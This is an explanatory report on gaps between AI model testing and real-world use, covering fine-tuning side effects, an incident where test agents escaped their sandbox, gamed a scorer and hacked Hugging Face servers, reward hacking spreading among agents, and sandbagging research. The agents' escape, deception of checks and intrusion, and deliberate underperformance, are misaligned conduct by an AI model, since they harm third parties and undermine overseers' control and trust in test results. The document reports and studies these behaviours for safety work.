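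The speed of that reversal calls for some caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that turned out to depend largely on the length of the training answers. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, so that it gives bad answers without any change in its tendencies. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured ability separately and compared each model with a control trained on the same questions with good answers. They found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

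*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task first, so stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. Researchers still disagree about the cause. For now, a company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose can't assume that the developer's tests of its behaviour still apply.

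### Open weights and company interfaces

A company that serves a model through its own interface can watch for misuse, close accounts, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It also cannot see what people do with their copies.

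Companies that sell fine-tuning have to give up some of this control, but they can inspect the data and test the result. In 2023 these checks were weak. None of the training data in the attacks by Qi and colleagues triggered OpenAI's safeguards. The team also trained a model whose harmfulness rate was 4% in an ordinary safety test but 63% when the request included a secret phrase. Companies can also mix safety examples into every customer's data. Adding 100 examples cut the harmfulness rate after one attack from 92% to 23%, still far above the original 1.8%.

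A company that offers its model through an interface can tighten its safeguards as attacks improve, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose them before release.

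## Why can the same model do more or less in use than in tests?

Two people can run the same weights, with no added training, and get very different results. Anyone who tests a model decides which safeguards to leave on, what the model can reach, how many copies to run and for how long. Its users may decide differently on every point, and they bring their own skill or lack of it. (Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, which the next section discusses.)

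In July 2026, danger came from a test in which OpenAI had given its models more freedom than customers get. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model will do more in the world than it did in its developer's tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model of similar scale. Each task asks an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. To estimate the most the models could do, OpenAI (2026) reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that block risky hacking in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and could install software packages only through an internal service.

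OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that this isolation had already failed during training in May, when agents began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the activity mattered. They rebuilt the internal service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

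On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, is the fullest outside account.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform. Their search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least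 one and obtained some private data. About 700 agents took part. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and the internal model for most of the rest.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and two days later it publicly acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

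Safeguards also hindered the defenders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, commercial providers' guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face analysed its logs on its own hardware with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

### Which conditions mattered

The clearest evidence concerns safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The weights were the same, so the model was still as skilled at hacking but less inclined to attempt such attacks under those conditions.

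OpenAI also had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which capable models use tools, and has asked California to require monitoring by law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

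The tasks made things worse because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those responsible for most of the attack used a very large amount of computing power to reason. Training had probably encouraged the agents to cheat, since cheating had become more common during one of the internal model's training runs and had sometimes earned a reward.

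The number of agents mattered too, because rare behaviour becomes likely over many runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board. A test with 300 agents would have about a 3% chance of including at least one such agent, while a test with 30,000 would have a 95% chance. If safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, the chance among 30,000 agents would fall to 3%, but among 3 million it would be 95% again. A popular product can reach that many runs quickly.

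The pass@k formula would have underestimated what the group could do, because it treats the agents as independent. After the first message they no longer were, and each new arrival could start from what the others had learned. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent coordinated much of the work, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

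The agents also influenced one another's decisions. One paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, judged the attack unethical and left.

OpenAI measured the effect of its production scaffold, but it did not vary the other conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at the company and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts. Still, the main facts are well documented. The incident showed that these models could break into a real, defended company, though it took hundreds of agents, several days and a lot of computing. A tester who watched a single agent for a few hours would have seen little more than cheating on a test.

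### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents on the message board shared both techniques and encouragement, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated them in experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

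These results come from several of the experiments, most of them with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| No other agents' work, but a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |

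The last row is the best evidence that propensity changed. These agents had no example to copy, so they must already have been able to write the cheat, and a single sentence made them much more willing to. Labels also affected willingness. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the same cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Because so many still copied it, the result suggests that seeing working code also helped.

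Cheating spread even without any sign of approval. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this effect. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Even so, a developer who tested Luna only on its own would have found a cheating rate less than a tenth of what it could reach in a team.

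### Experienced programmers with AI tools

When people use a model as an assistant, the outcome also depends on the person. METR ran a randomised trial of this in 2025. According to the blogger Simon Willison, it recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed tasks from their own open-source projects, where they knew the code well. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The AI tools did well on programming benchmarks, but developers took 19% longer on the tasks for which they could use them, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

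That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR (2026) has tried to update it. From August 2025, METR followed 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, over more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals ranged from a substantial time saving to a 9% increase in time.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, so those who expected the most from it often declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lacked many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably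 discouraged some people.

Other methods give higher estimates but have their own biases. In METR's May 2026 survey, people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the trial had measured a slowdown at about that time. Both results may be right, because the value of someone's work can rise without the person getting faster. METR (2026) also had a language model read records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but METR treats them as a loose upper limit. A task that AI makes 13 times faster may be one that nobody would have done without it.

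### Novices in a biology laboratory

The gap between tests and use matters most where a model might help an untrained person do something dangerous. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run that summer, of whether such models help beginners with laboratory work.

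In one trial, researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

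Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. At almost every intermediate step, more people succeeded with AI than without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

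Novices gain much more from a model when they work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks. Those with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The same review suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear effect of previous biology experience, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly all their participants were novices.

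One explanation for the weak results in the laboratory is that practical skill comes from experience, which a chatbot can't supply. Another is that the models' advice was often wrong, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* when they examined the participants' conversations with the models. They also found that newer models give more accurate advice. Better models can therefore remove one of the obstacles that held the novices back, and the trial can't show how much the remaining ones would matter, so it is less reassuring than it first appears.

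Laboratory work is still harder for AI than exams. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists used AI heavily but got less help from it with experiments. Benchmarks may hide this difference. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that many benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images.

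### Being right every time

A user who has to rely on a model needs it to succeed every time, but most tests measure how often it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ

Unlike pass@k, which needs only one success, this measure falls as k increases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used it to test how reliably 18 models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. Models had no tools and tried each question six times.

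The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers required all 16 answers in a family to be correct, four for each of its four questions, the models' average fell to 86%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, it would have fallen to 61%. The actual figure was higher because failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

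A model's failure on one question was weak evidence that it would fail the variants. In most families of four variants where one of the better models made a mistake, it answered the other three questions correctly every time. A tester who asks only one form of a question can therefore easily miss a weakness or overestimate its importance.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions, or miscounted objects, often by one. More reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

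The exam understates how reliable models are on ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody gave them the variants or repeated the questions, so there is no human score to compare with 86%. The result should still concern anyone who automates a process, because an occasional error that is tolerable when someone checks each answer may not be when a program acts on thousands of them.

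### Memory and continual learning

All these differences arise while the weights stay fixed. A model's behaviour can also change over time because of what it has stored outside them. In the Hugging Face incident, the messages outlasted the agents that wrote them, so an agent that started on 11 July had three days of other agents' discoveries to read. It could do much more than an agent that had started on 8 July, although both had the same weights.

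How long such an influence lasts depends on what the system keeps. Vaid gave agents a second problem after they had seen a cheat accepted on the first. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. Other kinds of notes might pass on more of the influence, as the message board did. Testers can at least examine stored notes, delete them and return the system to its original state.

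Continual learning would make this much harder, because the model would update its own weights as people used it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) described the idea in December 2025, when no company had released a general-purpose model that learned this way. Some products had come close. The company Cursor updated its code-completion model several times a day, and several developers had given their chatbots a memory of past conversations.

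If a model kept learning, its capabilities and propensities could drift away from those its developer tested. A pharmaceutical company's copy might gradually become better at designing dangerous molecules without anyone there intending it. An insurance agent's copy might pick up a bias that the developer had removed. There could soon be as many versions as users, and the people who changed them would usually know much less about testing than the developer. Wilf-Townsend stresses that this is speculative, and that continual learning may be little more than a better memory.

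If such models arrive, a single test before release will measure only their initial capabilities. Developers would need to let a copy learn from ordinary and malicious use, then test it again to measure how quickly it changes. They could also keep the original weights and restore them if a copy became dangerous, but only for copies on their own servers.

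## Can testing show that a model cannot do something?

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to show that it can't help anyone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Showing that it can is much easier, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task under some conditions, while even a hundred failures show only that those attempts failed.

### What a hundred failures prove

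Failures do limit how often the model would succeed if the testers carried on in the same way. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, so that the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

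upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model that fails a task in all 100 test attempts could still have a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, a user who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The test therefore can't rule out that a user who tries as many times as the testers did would very probably succeed.

Testers have to make far more attempts than the user would. To show with the same confidence that a user who makes m attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, they need about 58 × m attempts without a single success. For a user who makes 100 attempts, that means about 5,800. On AISI's hacking tasks, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so 5,800 attempts would cost about $58,000 per task.

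This bound applies to a single task. If testers try 100 different tasks once each and the model fails them all, the 3% bounds its average success rate across tasks of that kind. The model might still succeed every time on one task in fifty.

The bound also assumes that nothing makes all the attempts fail together. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do a task, and that it would succeed on most attempts if able. Suppose also that their setup has a 10% chance of containing a fault, such as a missing tool, that would make any model fail. After 100 failures, the probability that the model has the ability is still 9%. A million more failures would leave that figure unchanged, because the same fault could explain them all. But if the model also failed in a second, independently built setup with the same 10% risk, the probability would fall to about 1%. After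 a hundred attempts or so, testers learn more by changing the conditions than by repeating the test.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the best performance that testers could have drawn out of the model. Most causes are mundane, such as the low token limit in AISI's hacking tests, an unsuitable scaffold, or gpt-oss's refusal to answer questions about biology.

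Developers make such mistakes with their own models. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests had not always used basic techniques like letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers. It thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much.

The wording of a prompt can matter in ways that nobody expects. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They therefore count a model as possessing a capability if any reasonable prompt would bring it out, even one that nobody has found. (A prompt that supplies the ability itself doesn't count, such as one that includes a whole dictionary for a translation task.)

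Testers can find many of these problems by reading failed runs, as METR does when it looks for failures with an easy fix. This is harder if the model performs badly on purpose.

### Sandbagging and test recognition

A model is sandbagging if it conceals its capabilities by performing below them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer could cause this by accident. For example, a model trained not to refuse may stop refusing openly but learn to give poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. Safety researchers worry most that a model might sandbag to serve some goal of its own.

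Frontier models already have many of the skills needed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. Research reviewed by Taylor and colleagues shows that models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. They can also lower their performance to imitate a weaker model, and they have schemed in scenarios that researchers designed for the purpose. But in December 2025 the group thought basic monitoring would probably still catch a current model that sandbagged.

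Developers now plan for the possibility that testing won't show what a model cannot do. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a formal level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it can find out about its own circumstances and get around basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model would seriously undermine human control.

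Recognising a test doesn't in itself lower a model's score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had read the paper describing their benchmark and used that knowledge to try to inflate their scores. Test recognition leads testers to underestimate a capability only if the model also has a reason to do badly or a trained habit of doing so.

A model also has to sandbag very consistently to hide an ability throughout a long test. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time when it tries, but deliberately fails 99 attempts out of 100. Over 100 attempts, testers would have a 55% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Repeated testing offers little reassurance, however, if training has made the failure almost automatic, which is the case researchers have studied most closely.

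### Recovering a hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how large the elicitation gap is. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Because they could measure each model's performance with the password, they knew how much there was to recover.

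Fine-tuning on a single correct worked solution often recovered most of the lost performance in programming and mathematics, where each answer is long. MMLU required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Unlocking one ability also tended to unlock others, even those hidden behind a different password.

The method was less effective when the examples were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, outperformed Llama 7B but didn't reach their own full ability, however many examples they saw. They also fell short at explaining mistakes in code, apparently because they couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

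When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the performance. As usual, it needed some reasonable attempts to start from. Training on examples and reinforcement learning could both fail on the abilities that matter most. If a model is better than any human expert at a task, nobody can write the examples, and experts may not recognise a good answer.

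These experiments tested whether people could recover an ability they knew was there. Testers usually don't know whether there is one to recover, and Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied that problem with a game. A red team prepared five versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Two were sandbaggers, which did at least 10 percentage points better on some task when given a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. The investigators, a blue team, then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

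In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. The sandbaggers were hard to spot because the red team had trained them on the output of a real weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Probes, which are simple classifiers used to find signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged double negatives.

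In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers per task. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number as if it had called them all sandbaggers.

Elicitation worked in the game even though detection failed. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters to someone investigating the model's motives, but anyone measuring only its capability can use the higher score either way.

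Testers do have to train the model on the right task. In the auditing game, teaching the models not to refuse and training them on tasks where they weren't sandbagging both had little effect. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one ability easily unlocked others, but they had trained on abilities that were locked. If a model already does its best on the training tasks, there is no hidden ability there to unlock. Testers worried about biological weapons therefore can't count on training in ordinary chemistry to reveal a model's hidden abilities.

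Hofstätter and colleagues also studied elicitation with password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Such models are only a stand-in for a model that sandbags for its own reasons, which Taylor's group warns might resist training in ways that a password-locked one doesn't. It might also be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about its plan and investigators could read the reasoning. Taylor's group tested only ten models, including those from a practice round, with one blue team and tasks that had clear answers. Fine-tuning on good examples is the best method available, but nobody has shown that it would work on a model that deliberately hides its capabilities.

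### Margins and retesting in company frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would call for stronger protection and how developers will look for those abilities. Of the twelve policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven cover elicitation and nine cover how often to test. Most define capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons.

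Because tests miss some capabilities and models keep improving, a developer who wants to act in time needs a margin below the threshold and a rule for when to test again. Anthropic once set numbers for both. Its early policy required a large enough buffer that a model would stay below the threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold. From October 2024, the company required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing, so doubling both the compute and the efficiency of training increases it fourfold.

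Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in its October 2024 revision, after finding that it couldn't predict a larger model's abilities confidently enough to know whether a test left that much room. A sixfold buffer was probably too small anyway. By Epoch AI's central estimate, training models to reason improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, so that improvement alone could have used up the whole buffer.

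Anthropic has since dropped the fixed retesting rule too. Under the current version (3.4) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that, in its own judgement, is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

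These are the three companies' current approaches:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for what tests miss | An argument about the overall risk, with no fixed margin | Treats a model as over a threshold if it can't rule this out | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before a critical level |
| When it reassesses a model | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a model is significantly more capable or risky | During development and after release | A quick check after post-training, and a full assessment if abilities have risen enough to matter |
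| Main change in 2026 | Rewrote its policy around regular risk reports | Began rewriting its main framework | Added lower levels that call for proportionate safeguards |

Anthropic made the most fundamental change. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. In its new reports, Anthropic weighs a model's abilities together with its tendencies and the safeguards around it, so it can argue that the model is safe enough without having to show that the model is incapable.

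Anthropic also stopped promising to keep risk low regardless of what its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such limits is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't honour. It adds that the value of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

OpenAI's approach follows most directly from the asymmetry between success and failure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world, and the company has counted models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had reached it. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded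 in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, so waiting for proof would have lost the company more than three weeks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Taken literally, the rule would put every model over every threshold, since no test rules out everything, so OpenAI has to judge how much doubt is enough, and it can judge wrongly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since announced that it is replacing its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

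Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alerts. It may also move an alert that a model has already set off, if it decides the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the alert was a poor indicator, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

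### Conclusions with an expiry date

No test can establish what a model will never do, but a narrower conclusion is often enough. A developer that plans to release a model through its own service needs to know whether the likely users could do serious harm with it before the next assessment, and a good test can give useful evidence about that.

Testers can get evidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task by testing it on something easier. If a model can't answer basic questions about a laboratory method, even with good prompts and some fine-tuning, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through the whole procedure. OpenAI uses such tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't treat a high score as proof that the model has. Once models pass these tests, testers need harder tasks, more expert judgment, or trials with people, all of which take longer and give less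 certain results.

Testers can also check how the score changes as they put in more effort. If ten times the tokens, a better scaffold and fine-tuning on correct examples all leave the score unchanged, they have some reason to think other people won't get much further soon. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was in AISI's simulated attacks on corporate networks, the test has found only a lower limit on what the model can do.

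How hard a company needs to test for a dangerous ability depends on how hard others will try to draw it out. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may try much harder than the company did in its tests. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that than it does. For this one ability, the company can learn a lot from how much its own researchers gain from the model, but it has no comparable source of evidence for biological weapons.

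Together, these kinds of evidence might support a statement such as, "The model never succeeded in 300 attempts at this attack. We fine-tuned it on similar attacks, used three scaffolds and allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and it never refused. Its success rate under these conditions is probably below 1%. We will test again in six months, or sooner if we retrain the model or a better method appears." A regulator could check every part of this statement, and a competitor could try to disprove it.

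Such a statement is most useful while the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, the statement has to remain true for as long as people keep copies.

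## Do computing thresholds in law catch the models they are meant to catch?

Testing a frontier model for a dangerous ability takes a lot of expert work, and the result goes out of date. Legislators wanted a rule that a developer could apply before building the model, and most chose training compute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already begun using the same threshold.

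### Europe's presumption

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. These developers have to evaluate their models, including by simulating attacks on them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. Because capabilities are hard to establish, the Act treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as having them unless its developer can show otherwise.

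The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and may argue at the same time that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as benchmark results, training data and the number of users. It can change the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation, and the Act mentions more efficient algorithms as a possible reason.

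People who modify another company's model can become responsible for the result. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the largest Llama 3 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a modifier would have to use more compute than the amount that triggers the presumption. An outsider who turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1 would have stayed under the limit, since even by the higher estimate, that training took about a fifth of the compute used in pretraining.

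### The American line at 10²⁶

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A company therefore can't stay below the line by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. SB 53 has two levels of duties:

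| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months |

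Most of these duties concern particular models. If a company trains one model above the threshold and ten below it, the framework and the incident reports have to cover only the model above it. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

The law also covers modified models narrowly. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. On a plain reading, someone who downloads a frontier model and spends $100 on removing its refusals takes on no duties, even though the modified model took more than 10²⁶ operations in total to train.

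The law applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes specialised models however much compute they used. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

New York and Illinois also use 10²⁶. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The draft Great American AI Act, which members of both parties in Congress have circulated but not introduced, uses the same threshold. It would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If it passed in that form, 10²⁶ would be the main American threshold,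 and states could not lower it during those three years. Three newer federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Why legislators chose compute

California's instructions for revising the definition summarize well what legislators want from a threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a web page inviting public comments, lists what the department must consider. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law will apply to them. The determination should be simple, and others should be able to verify it.

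A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance by multiplying the planned number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. An inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips, the running time and the data centre's bill. Nobody can do this with a benchmark score, because it doesn't exist until after training and depends on the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget.

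Compute also tracks cost. At the speed Meta's chips achieved when training Llama 3, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final training run alone would cost roughly $140 million. A university laboratory can't reach such a threshold by accident, and a company that reaches it can probably afford legal and safety staff. This is one of Heim and Koessler's arguments for compute thresholds.

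The main argument for computing thresholds is that compute correlates with capability, and so with risk. The evidence in earlier sections supports this for models built in the same period and in the same way, but the correlation is much weaker for models built in different years or by different methods.

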